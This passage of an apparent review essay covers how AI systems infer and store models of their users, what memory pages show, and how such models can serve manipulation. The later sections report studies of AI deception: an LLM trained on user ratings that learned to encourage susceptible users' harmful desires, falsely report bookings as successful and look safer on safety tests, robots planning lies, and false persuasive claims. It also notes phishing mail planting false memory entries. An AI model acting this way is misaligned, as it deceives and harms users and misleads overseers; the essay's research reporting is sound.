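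The follow-up, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), had better results. It assigned 246 people to a chatbot with no display, a fixed display, or a display that changed with every message. The displays showed six of the chatbot's traits, including toxicity and sycophancy. Participants with either display were better at predicting and judging the chatbot's behaviour, by about 0.36 standard deviations, and were less overconfident about their predictions. The changing display outperformed the fixed one by 0.32 standard deviations. A model's representation of its user also changes during a conversation, so a changing display of it may also work better than a fixed one. Nobody has yet run an experiment of this size in which the display shows the user model.

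### What people want to do with inferences about themselves

TalkTuner's four categories leave out most of what a chatbot might infer about someone. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a much wider range of inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The researchers' program used a language model to extract facts from a user's messages and then infer things the user had never stated, such as goals, relationships and personality traits. Each inference came with the messages it was based on. ChatGPT itself may not have made the same inferences.

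Each participant rated about 12 inferences, half chosen by the participant and half chosen by the program as especially sensitive. Participants considered 77 per cent of the 215 inferences accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. Most participants were more curious than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. The table shows that surprise mattered as well as intrusiveness.

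| How the participant rated the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest on both intrusiveness and surprise | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

The remedy participants wanted depended on why they objected to an inference. Some inferences were wrong, and participants wanted to correct or delete them. When one person pasted a job advertisement into a chat, the program recorded details from the advertisement as facts about that person. It also recorded an interest in acting for someone who had only wanted ideas for an acting class. Other inferences were right, but participants wanted to limit who could use them. Average comfort was 3.75 with ChatGPT itself using inferences in future conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using them, and 2.34 with outside tools using them to act on the user's behalf.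 Some inferences had been useful only for a particular task, and participants wanted these to expire.

TalkTuner's arrows offer only the first of these remedies. It is easy to restrict an inference or make it expire when it is a written statement, because a list of permitted uses or an expiry date can be attached to it. Neither can be attached to an attribute in a model's activations. The participants also relied on the messages behind each inference to decide whether it was a mistake and what to do about it. TalkTuner gives a percentage for each estimate but doesn't show which message led to it.

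*Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) makes a good argument for letting people correct a model's inferences after the fact, which is that people are bad at preventing them. In its survey, 240 people read short texts and judged which of eight attributes, such as age or income, a language model could infer. They did only slightly better than chance. When they tried to rewrite a text so that a model could no longer infer the attribute, they succeeded 28 per cent of the time. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective. Making the text vaguer or more ambiguous worked better, and ChatGPT's rewrites did better than people's. The researchers acknowledge that their sample was young and familiar with AI. The texts also imitated strangers' online comments, so people might judge their own messages differently.

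### Models opened to students

Teaching software has a longer history of letting people inspect its model of them. Many tutoring programs keep a learner model, which represents what a student knows and misunderstands, and use it to adapt the teaching. An open learner model is one the student can see, and sometimes teachers and parents can too. Unlike TalkTuner's panel, it covers the student's beliefs as well as attributes, because it records misunderstandings.

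Susan Bull and Judy Kay developed a widely used framework for describing these systems, and Bull reviewed the field in 2020. New systems still appear, such as the electronic textbook in *MetaCQ* (2025). Some reasons for opening the model apply equally to chatbots. *Towards Mining Creative Thinking Patterns from Educational Data* (2022) lists making the model more accurate, giving people access to their own data, and increasing their confidence in the system. Other reasons are specific to teaching, such as helping students reflect on their progress.

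Few experiments have measured whether students learn more as a result. In 2017, Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven published two classroom experiments with about 300 pupils who were learning to solve equations. In the smaller one, pupils who could see and assess their learner model learned more. In the larger one, seeing the model helped only when the program also let pupils help choose their next problems. This fits the comments of TalkTuner's users, who valued the panel more when they could act on it. But a chatbot can't test its estimate of a user's income the way a tutoring program can test its model of a pupil, by setting another equation.

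How designers present the model matters too. *TrueLearn* (2023), which describes software for recommending educational material, warns that users differ in how well they understand these displays, and that studies have found some kinds of chart easier to use than others. *A Framework for Facilitating Self-Regulation in Responsive Open Learning Environments* (2014), drawing on Bull and Kay, says that trust and credibility are also essential.

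Designers of learner models have also had to decide how much a student may change. A student who can edit the model freely can claim to know fractions and skip the exercises. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018) cites research on students' preferences among three arrangements: editing the entry directly, persuading the program to change it (for instance by answering a test question correctly), or negotiating with the program until the two agree or record that they don't. A chatbot could let its user edit a harmless entry, such as a taste in films, but ask for evidence before changing one that the user has a reason to misstate, such as whether they are an adult.

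## Keeping the user model outside the network

A developer can have the system write its user model as text and read it before answering, instead of editing activations. Correcting the model then means changing a sentence, and the change lasts until someone or something rewrites it. Researchers have built written records for story characters, computer users and programmers, and the major chatbots now keep them for their users. But a chatbot also reads the conversation, so its record may not contain everything that affects its answer.

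### Belief graphs for characters in a story

Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, describe SymbolicToM, a program that gives a language model something like the robots' separate records. In one of their stories, Alice leaves some celery in a basket, and Bob moves it to a box after she has gone. SymbolicToM keeps one graph of what is true, one of what each character believes, and one of what each character thinks each of the others believes. A graph consists of people, objects and places, with links for the relations between them. Bob's move adds this link to his graph:

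(celery, box, is in)

SymbolicToM stores each link with the sentence it came from. It reads the story one sentence at a time and updates the graphs in five steps:

1. A model trained to detect contradictions finds the links in the graph of true facts that the new sentence contradicts.
2. A language model states the resulting situation, such as "The celery is in the box", and another tool turns this into a link.
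3. The program identifies the witnesses, who are all the characters connected to the new link, usually because they are in the same room.
4. It deletes the contradicted links.
5. It makes similar changes in the witnesses' graphs. It changes Bob's view of Alice only if both of them were witnesses.

To work out where Bob thinks Alice will look, the program selects the graph of Bob's view of Alice and asks a language model where the celery is. The model gets only the sentences attached to that graph. Those sentences don't include Bob's move, so the model should answer "basket".

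On ToMi, a large set of stories like the Sally-Anne test, the graphs raised GPT-3's accuracy by 38 percentage points to 92 per cent. On unfamiliar stories, they also worked better than training. A smaller GPT-3 model trained on ToMi scored 98.5 per cent on it, but only 32 to 68 per cent on three sets of stories with a different structure. On those three sets, GPT-4 scored 58, 62 and 97 per cent without the graphs, and 100 per cent on all three with them. Newer models can pass simple tests of this kind unaided, so SymbolicToM is now more interesting for its design than its scores.

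The update rule is cruder than the one in the Toulouse robots. Taken literally, it lets anyone who enters a room learn everything the program has stored about that room, including what is in a closed box. The graphs also contain only positive statements, so they can't record that Alice has found the basket empty. The researchers built no tool for editing the graphs. An inspector who changed a link would also have to change the sentence attached to it, because the language model reads only the sentences.

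*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) replaces this machinery with two prompts. A language model is first prompted to list each change in the form "[time] agent | belief | evidence", then to give an answer that follows the list. This method is much simpler to build, but a language model now writes the whole record, and the method's benefit varied between models.

### Statements about a person at a computer

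*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that records far more than where objects are. It observes people through screenshots, notifications or emails, and writes statements in ordinary English about their habits, preferences, knowledge and beliefs. Each statement comes with a confidence score, a decay score for how fast it goes out of date, the observations it is based on, and an explanation of the inference. The table shows the paper's example of how new evidence changes an entry, with both scores out of 10.

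| | Statement | Confidence | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old entry | User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing | 6 | 4 |
| New evidence | User messaged ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting | 6 | 2 |
| Revised entry | User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes | 10 | 1 |

Before an observation reaches the record, a filter estimates whether the user would want to share it. The filter should let through an email about a conference, for example, but block a bank password. A language model then drafts new statements, and the program searches the record for similar ones and revises them. In this search, it multiplies each entry's relevance by

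γ = exp(−2αt)

where α is the decay score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is the entry's age in days. After one day, an entry with a decay score of 0.1 keeps 82 per cent of its relevance, and one with a score of 0.4 keeps 45 per cent. If an entry's confidence falls to zero, the program keeps it for inspection but normally leaves it out of searches.

The researchers also built an assistant, Gumbo, that uses the record to make suggestions. Its Memory page lets users edit, delete and add statements. Other programs can't change the record without the user's permission.

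In the first test, the program read the last 200 emails of 18 people, who judged 76 per cent of its statements correct. The researchers checked the confidence scores with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct statement and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. The program scored 0.17, and a version that couldn't search old entries scored 0.36. Giving every statement a confidence of 76 per cent would have scored about 0.18, almost as good as the program, though Shaikh and colleagues call it well calibrated. In a second test, five people used Gumbo for five days and judged 79 per cent of the statements correct. The Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from giving every statement a confidence of 50 per cent. Most of the error came from low confidence in true statements, which is the safer kind of mistake. Even so, an inspector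 can learn little from the confidence scores, except that statements with the highest score were always correct in the email test.

Plain English makes the record easy to check but uncomfortable to read. Gumbo correctly recorded that one participant was unhappy at work. Another participant said they would hide even true statements about their abilities.

Outsiders can also affect the record. One participant's record included, with fairly high confidence, an interest that came from a phishing email. Someone could therefore try to influence a person's assistant by sending emails designed to add false entries. Because each entry is linked to its evidence, the user can at least trace a strange entry back to the email.

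### A second agent that models the programmer

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two agents, one that writes code and one that keeps a record of the programmer. The paper's sample profile describes a senior backend developer who prefers TypeScript, likes concise replies, wants any questions asked at the start, and writes tests first. The record has three levels: full transcripts of past sessions, an analysis of each session, and the overall profile.

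After each session, the second agent analyses the transcript and updates the profile. During a session, the coding agent can query the second agent about what the programmer probably wants. The second agent may search the older records before it replies with suggestions and a confidence score.

The researchers tested the system on 500 real software problems. Simulated users with different preferences and a history of earlier sessions gave it vague instructions. With the second agent, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 59.7 per cent of the problems, compared with 18.1 per cent for an ordinary coding agent. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4 and 13.5.) The old transcripts alone helped much less, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet they lowered the success rate from 18.7 to 14.4 per cent. An organised record can be more useful than the raw history.

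It is less clear why the gain was so large. The tests check whether the code works, and many of the recorded preferences, such as how to name a branch, don't affect whether it does. Some simulated users answered only the first question they were asked, so the profile may have helped mainly by showing the agent how to question each user. The coding agent also had advice from a second model, which may have contributed to the gain.

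In a three-week trial, 17 professional developers used the system for their own work. They accepted 74 per cent of its 174 suggestions outright and another 12 per cent with changes. The trial had no comparison group, so it shows that developers found the suggestions acceptable, but not that they worked better with them. Developers could change or reject a suggestion, but this didn't directly correct the entry behind it. Zhou and colleagues recommend that users be able to delete what the system stores about them.

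### What the chatbots show their users

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep information from one conversation to the next, but they show users different amounts of it. The table summarises the companies' help pages: OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* (as of October 2026), Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* (as of November), and two pages from Google, one of which dates from March and may have changed.

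| | What the user can see | What the user can change | What else can affect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary of its memory, and sources listed under some replies | Correct or delete remembered details, or ask ChatGPT not to mention them | Details missing from the summary, and factors missing from the sources |
| Claude | A list of topics with their full text | Edit or delete any topic | Past chats, which Claude cites when it searches them |
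| Gemini | Entries the user has added, and a list of connected apps | Add entries, disconnect apps, delete chats | Past chats, and information from apps such as Gmail and YouTube |

ChatGPT used to keep a list of separate memories, which some users can still choose. The newer version continually rewrites a broader summary using a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming", according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. By OpenAI's own measure, factual recall rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026. But users who check the summary may find different text a week later, and OpenAI states that the summary may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable.

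Anthropic says that Claude's list of topics shows everything it remembers. By default, Claude doesn't store information about sensitive subjects such as health or religion. If users allow it to, Claude shows a notice each time it does so. It never stores some details, including criminal history and immigration status. If an organisation turns memory off, Anthropic keeps the existing entries, but members can no longer see or delete them.

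Gemini relies more on its sources than on a list of conclusions. Users can add facts for it to remember (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*) and ask whether a reply used past chats (9to5Google, 2026). They can also have Gemini rewrite a reply without personalisation. Comparing the two replies tests how the stored information affects the answer, which reading a list can't do.

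Deleting what an assistant has stored about a user often takes more than one step. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT or Claude doesn't delete memories made from it. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" only reduces future mentions and leaves the source in place. To remove information from a connected app in Gemini, a user has to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app.

### An age the user can appeal against

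OpenAI also estimates whether each ChatGPT user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals include the general topics of the user's chats, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account. If the system predicts that someone is under 18, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay. This can happen even if the user has given an adult's date of birth or the account previously had adult access.

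The account settings show which age category applies, but users can't edit it. An adult misclassified as a minor can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, an identity document or both. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting that user's age. Like some tutoring programs, ChatGPT asks for evidence before it changes the category, so the user has to give Persona a photograph or a document to correct the system's mistake. Persona deletes the selfies and documents within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

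OpenAI describes the signals in general terms, but its description of the settings page mentions only the category, not what led to it. The correction also applies only to the account, so the language model may still infer the user's age from what they write, as LLaMa2Chat did.

### Independent audits of stored memories

The finding that ChatGPT wrote 96 per cent of its memory entries itself comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined 2,050 entries from the older list of memories, which users had obtained through their legal right of access and donated. Of these entries, 28 per cent contained personal data and 52 per cent contained psychological information, such as that a user had been feeling lonely. Most of the psychological entries were about what users wanted. Only 11 per cent of them, or about 6 per cent of all entries, contained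 beliefs, which the researchers defined to include values and self-image. The entries therefore contained little about what users might be mistaken about.

Dash and colleagues conclude that 84 per cent of the memories were directly grounded in what users wrote. That figure is based on how many of an entry's words appear anywhere in the user's history, including earlier memories, so a long history could produce a high score by chance. Their better measure used a language model to judge whether each entry followed from the conversation. The model rated 77 per cent of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logically inferred, and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported.

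This audit checked whether the visible entries were accurate. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) looked for information that the visible entries left out. In June and July 2026, they talked to five chatbots as two invented people, revealing up to 83 personal attributes without asking the chatbots to remember them. They gave the attributes unusual values that a chatbot was unlikely to guess. They then compared each chatbot's memory page with its answers to questions, with access to past chats turned off. The first three columns of figures are percentages of the 83 attributes. The last is the percentage of answers that still revealed an attribute after the researchers had deleted everything.

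| Chatbot | On the memory page | When asked what it remembers | When asked about each attribute | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8 | 31.3 | 71.1 | 26.7 |
| Claude | 25.3 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.6 |
| Gemini | 0 | 16.9 | 30.1 | 0.0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 18.1 | 34.9 | 23.8 |
| Replika | 38.6 | 42.2 | 48.2 | 13.4 |

ChatGPT could state 71.1 per cent of the attributes but showed only 39.8 per cent on its memory page. Asking it what it remembered, which OpenAI suggests as a way to check, revealed even fewer. Claude's page and its answers covered the same number of attributes, but not all the same ones. Using all three methods, the researchers found 31.3 per cent of the attributes, so Claude could state about five that weren't on its page.

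The results after deletion are less certain. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to propagate, which might explain some of ChatGPT's answers. Copilot's rate fell from 23.8 to 1.9 per cent, for no obvious reason, when the researchers repeated the experiment with conversations that included phrases such as "remember this". The experiments used only two invented people, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that memory pages can be incomplete.

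### When the record leaves something out

A profile can respond correctly to editing and still omit something that affects its user. An early example is Google's Ad Settings page, which showed people the interests and demographic details Google associated with them. For *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014), Datta and colleagues had automated browsers visit web pages about substance abuse. The visits changed the ads the browsers later received, but the settings page did not reflect this. Removing interests from the page did change the ads, so anyone who had tested the page only by editing it would have concluded that it worked.

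One possible explanation is that advertisers targeted visitors to those pages without using Google's profile. Datta and colleagues didn't claim that the problem was widespread, but their result shows the need for two separate tests: changing an entry to see whether it affects behaviour, and changing something outside the record to see whether the record is complete.

A chatbot's written record is likely to fail the second test, because the network builds an implicit user model from the conversation whatever the record contains. If the man whom Gemma 2 treated as a woman had a written entry giving his gender as male, the network would process both that entry and his messages about clothing design, and it is an open question which would affect its answers more. A famous name can also change a model's answers even when the record has no entry about the person.

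The research systems have similar gaps. When Gumbo generates suggestions, its language model reads the statements together with the observations behind them. Deleting a statement may therefore not remove its influence if the same screenshot also supports another statement. In ToM-SWE, the coding agent decides whether to consult the record, and it also infers things about the programmer directly from their instructions.

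### Making the record the only route

SymbolicToM avoids this problem because the model that answers the question never sees the full story. A chatbot could work in the same way. One model would read the conversation and write down the request and the relevant facts about the user. A second model would answer from these alone. If the separation worked, it would satisfy

P(answer | conversation) = P(answer | request, record)

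Two users with the same written request and the same record would then be equally likely to get any given answer, whatever their slang or hobbies. An auditor could test this by changing such cues while keeping the request and record fixed.

The second model would still infer things about the user. Given the entry "works night shifts", it might assume a low income and recommend cheaper options. But the assumption could come only from text the user can read, and removing the entry would show its effect. The first model would need checking too, because it could put hidden cues in its wording of the request or omit facts more often for some kinds of user.

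This design would make some answers worse, because mistakes in the record would pass directly into them, as they did in SymbolicToM. On one of the three sets of altered stories, the graphs lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL, an open model from Google, from 86 to 76 per cent. Rewording the stories also led to more errors in the graphs, although most models still answered questions about beliefs better with the graphs than without them. These experiments measured the loss of accuracy only on simple questions, mostly about where an object is, and ordinary conversation contains much more that a record could leave out.

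A neutral version of a request can also leave out details needed to answer it. Dash and colleagues trained models to remove personal information from questions. In their example, a user's statement that they really need to quit smoking cannabis becomes a general question about ways to quit. More than 94 per cent of the rewritten questions no longer revealed the sensitive information. The researchers say the rewriting preserved the users' intent, but they measured this by similarity in meaning, and the best average score was only 0.59, where 1 means identical. They didn't compare the answers to the original and rewritten questions. A woman in their data gave her age, weight and symptoms to ask whether she might have a serious condition. No chatbot could give her useful advice without those details, so the record would have to include them.

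The quality of the record also depends on the model that writes it. When Zhou and colleagues used the small model GPT-5 nano to model the programmer, the system solved 38 per cent of a sample of 100 problems and each session cost about two cents more. Claude Sonnet 4 did better but added 17 cents, about 16 per cent of a session's usual cost. A chatbot that had to write a record before every reply would also be slower.

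A developer could limit these drawbacks by separating the two models only for decisions in which the user's identity shouldn't matter. An agent choosing the cheapest flight needs the date, the destination and any stated limits, but not the tone of the user's messages or the contents of their inbox. For advice about a symptom or a bereavement, using the full conversation is more important than keeping the models separate, so the written record would remain only a partial account of what shaped the answer.

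## How a model of the user can serve manipulation

Suppose a shop's chatbot works out that a customer wrongly believes cheap chargers ruin phone batteries. It can correct the customer, or leave the belief alone and recommend the most expensive charger. Both replies use the same accurate entry in the user model, so the customer can't tell from reading that entry which reply the chatbot will send.

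A system that manipulates someone this way goes through three steps. It infers a weakness or a mistaken belief, predicts how the person would react to different messages, and sends the message that serves its goal best. It can be thought of as choosing the message m with the highest value of

Σᵣ P(r | m, u) × V(r)

Here u is the user model, r is a possible reaction, P is the probability the system assigns to that reaction, and V is how much the reaction helps the system's goal. The same formula describes the robot that tells its partner about the salt, but that robot's goal is to get the pasta cooked, and it considers only true messages. An inspector who reads u does not learn the system's goal or which messages it may send.

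### Robots that plan a deception

In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin (2011) present a program that takes a robot, the hider, through all three steps using an explicit model of its opponent, a second robot called the seeker. The hider hides in one of three corridors and leaves a false clue, such as tracks, a sound or a source of heat, in another. The seeker can search only one corridor. The hider's model lists the seeker's possible actions and what each outcome is worth to the seeker.

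The program first checks whether deception would pay. In the examples that Wagner and Arkin worked through, the condition was

α > 0.49 and β < −0.33

where α measures how much the robot's result depends on the other's choice, and β measures how far their interests agree. In a cooperative game β is 1, so the robot has no reason to deceive. In a competitive game it is −1. Of 1,000 randomly generated situations in a separate simulation, 19.1 per cent called for deception.

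The program then predicts how each false clue would change the seeker's beliefs. If the tracks, sound and heat all point to the right-hand corridor, it predicts that the seeker will consider that corridor 93 per cent likely and the other two about 3 per cent each. It chooses the clue that should bring the seeker closest to the target belief.

The hider deceives more reliably when it knows what the seeker can perceive, because a seeker without a microphone can't hear a false sound. In simulation, the hider could ask up to three questions about the seeker's sensors, which the seeker answered truthfully. The deception worked 78 per cent of the time with no questions and 95 per cent with three. A seeker that ignored the clues and guessed would have missed the hider 67 per cent of the time. The Toulouse robots use the same kind of knowledge, about what a person can perceive, to work out which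 video tape the person means.

The seekers were programmed to believe any clue they could detect, so these figures don't show how easily people would be fooled. In a test with real robots, the hider knocked over coloured markers to lay a false trail and escaped in 15 of 20 games. It would be expected to escape in two-thirds of games if the seeker just guessed, so the result is only weak evidence that the false trail worked. However, all five failures happened because the hider had knocked over the wrong markers or missed them.

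### Lies that fit what a person believes

Wagner and Arkin's robot deceives an enemy, but a robot can also have reasons to deceive a partner. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati start from an honest method of explanation. When a person finds a robot's plan strange, the robot looks for the smallest change to the person's beliefs that would make the plan look like the best one. Every change has to bring those beliefs closer to the robot's own model, because without that restriction the same search can produce lies.

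In one example, a person asks a robot in a damaged building for a photo of the swimming pool. The robot plans a detour, and the person, who has only the original floor plan, asks why.

| The robot's explanation | Changes to the person's beliefs | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Rubble is blocking the way in two places | 2 | Yes |
| There is no door between the engine room and the pool | 1 | No |
| Rubble is blocking that door | 1 | No |

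Both lies are shorter than the truth and would satisfy the person equally well. But inventing a lie can take much more computation. If the robot and the person each have 10 statements in their models and disagree on four, an honest search covers at most 2⁴, or 16, combinations. A search that includes false statements can cover up to 2²⁰, or about a million. Denying something in the robot's own model, such as the door, is easier because the robot doesn't have to invent anything.

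Explicit records would make these lies easy to detect, but only for an inspector who can see more than the user model. After the third explanation, the user model would correctly show that the person thinks the door is blocked, so nothing in it would look wrong. But the robot's own record would show the door as clear, and the source of the person's false belief would be the robot's message.

Even the honest method leaves some false beliefs in place. In the same building, a wall beside the pool has collapsed and opened another route. The robot doesn't mention this, because the rubble is enough to justify its plan. When the person later discovers the new route, the robot's explanation no longer justifies the plan.

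Chakraborti and Kambhampati also asked 147 people when such behaviour would be acceptable (*(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, 2019). The participants imagined a search for earthquake victims in which a false statement would help the team. Some judged their own lies to a human teammate, some a robot's lies to a human, and some their own lies to a robot. Opinion was split, with few people in the middle. Participants were about as willing to accept lies to a human from a robot as from a person, but were more comfortable lying to a robot. They were fairly open to false explanations, but support fell when the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, except when the teammate was a robot.

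These were reactions to an imagined emergency in which a lie might save lives. Kambhampati's *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives a more ordinary case, a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to make them eat healthily. Whether that is manipulation depends on whether the user would object on finding out. Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest that designers should either leave such behaviour out or get the user's consent in advance. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), an earlier version of the survey paper, Chakraborti notes that all its examples came from slightly modified algorithms he had developed to help robots explain themselves and cooperate with people.

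### Learning which users are susceptible

Someone has to program these robots to lie, but a language model can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, now old model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the users' situations, and in most settings another copy of Llama rated the replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

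In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as a temptation to take drugs. The researchers made some users susceptible, meaning they gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them. Each user's short character description implied that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others could make their own decisions.

Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else proper advice. Encouraging everyone would have earned bad ratings from the other 98 per cent, so the model had to tell the two groups apart to get the best score. It still learned to do this when no user was described as gullible.

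Another chatbot in the study had a booking tool that always failed, and it learned to tell users that their booking had gone through. None of them could see the error, so the same lie worked on all of them, and the chatbot didn't need to know anything about the individual user.

The researchers tried two kinds of safeguard. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, the harmful behaviour didn't fall much, but the model scored better on safety tests and so looked safer than it was. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to visit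 New York in such weather.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained therapy model scored no worse on these tests than the original model. Its written reasoning was also an unreliable warning, because the model nearly always justified the harmful advice there as good for the user.

The simulation shows what this kind of feedback can teach a model, but not how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that a new training signal based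 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. However, GPT-4o flattered users in general rather than targeting a susceptible few.

### How much knowing the person adds

Political persuasion experiments with real people can show whether having a model of someone makes it easier to change their mind, though most measure persuasion rather than manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject.

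*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that personal information about a user can make an AI system more persuasive. In the study, 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received personal information about the participant. GPT-4 with this information increased the odds that participants would agree with it more after the debate by 81.7 per cent, compared with a human opponent who had none. Without the information, the increase was 21.3 per cent and not statistically significant. If a human opponent had an even chance of success, GPT-4's chances would be about 64 per cent with the information and 55 per cent without it.

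That suggests a large benefit from personal information, but the estimate is imprecise. Each condition had only 150 debates, and the true value of the 81.7 per cent estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 161 per cent. Both figures also compare GPT-4 with people, which tests the benefit less directly than comparing GPT-4 with and without the information.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, made that direct comparison with far more people. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it. Others were trained on such data and nine facts about each person, such as age and party. The researchers also varied how the models chose what to say, so their results roughly show how much each step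 in the route matters.

| What the researchers changed | Step | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Used information about the person | Knowing the person | 0.43 |
| Chose among at least 12 possible replies by predicted persuasiveness, in open models | Predicting the reaction | 2.32 |
| Did the same in companies' own models | Predicting the reaction | 0.63 |
| Told the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | Choosing the message | 2.29 |

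No method of personalisation added more than one point in any experiment. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, so personalisation had roughly the same effect as one or two more claims. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages had little more effect than a single message sent to everyone.

A user model could still be useful for persuasion despite these results. An AI system given no profile can still learn about people from what they write, and the program that predicted reactions used the conversation so far, so the experiments mainly measure what extra information adds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message, perhaps partly because the system could respond to each person's objections. It also had more opportunities to present facts.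 Argyle and colleagues, however, found little advantage from interaction.

A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If personalisation moved 2 per cent of people by 21 points and had no effect on the rest, the average gain would be about 0.4 points. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot similarly used a tactic that succeeded with a few users and would have failed with the others. By contrast, facts about a political issue may persuade many kinds of people, so a persuader has less need to tell them apart.

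### Persuasion by volume

Recent models can out-persuade experts, apparently by presenting more information than a person can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. The AI changed people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

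The researchers then limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and made it reply as slowly as the debaters. Its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The limits also cut the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The experiment didn't vary the number of claims separately from the length and speed of the messages, so it doesn't prove that making fewer claims removed the AI's advantage.

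Some of the study's human persuaders relied on getting to know the other person, though the study didn't test whether personal information helps. In 71 per cent of their conversations, they said they relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

Persuasion of this kind can still be deceptive. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and whether people felt a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. An inspector would have to check the claims to find this deception, because a readout of the user model wouldn't reveal it.

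The same ability can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Because the participants were unsure, the models could substantially raise or lower their belief in the theory, and the researchers' instructions determined which. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

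### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In most of these experiments, people agreed to discuss a chosen issue with an AI that argued openly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closer to testing manipulation. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

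The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects seen in studies haven't appeared in the real world.

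The result is reassuring about this form of covert political persuasion, but it doesn't show that hidden influence is always weak. The chatbot could argue only when one policy came up, so it may have had few chances. A shopping agent has a chance to influence its user every time they want to buy something. People may also hold political opinions more firmly than a preference between two flights.

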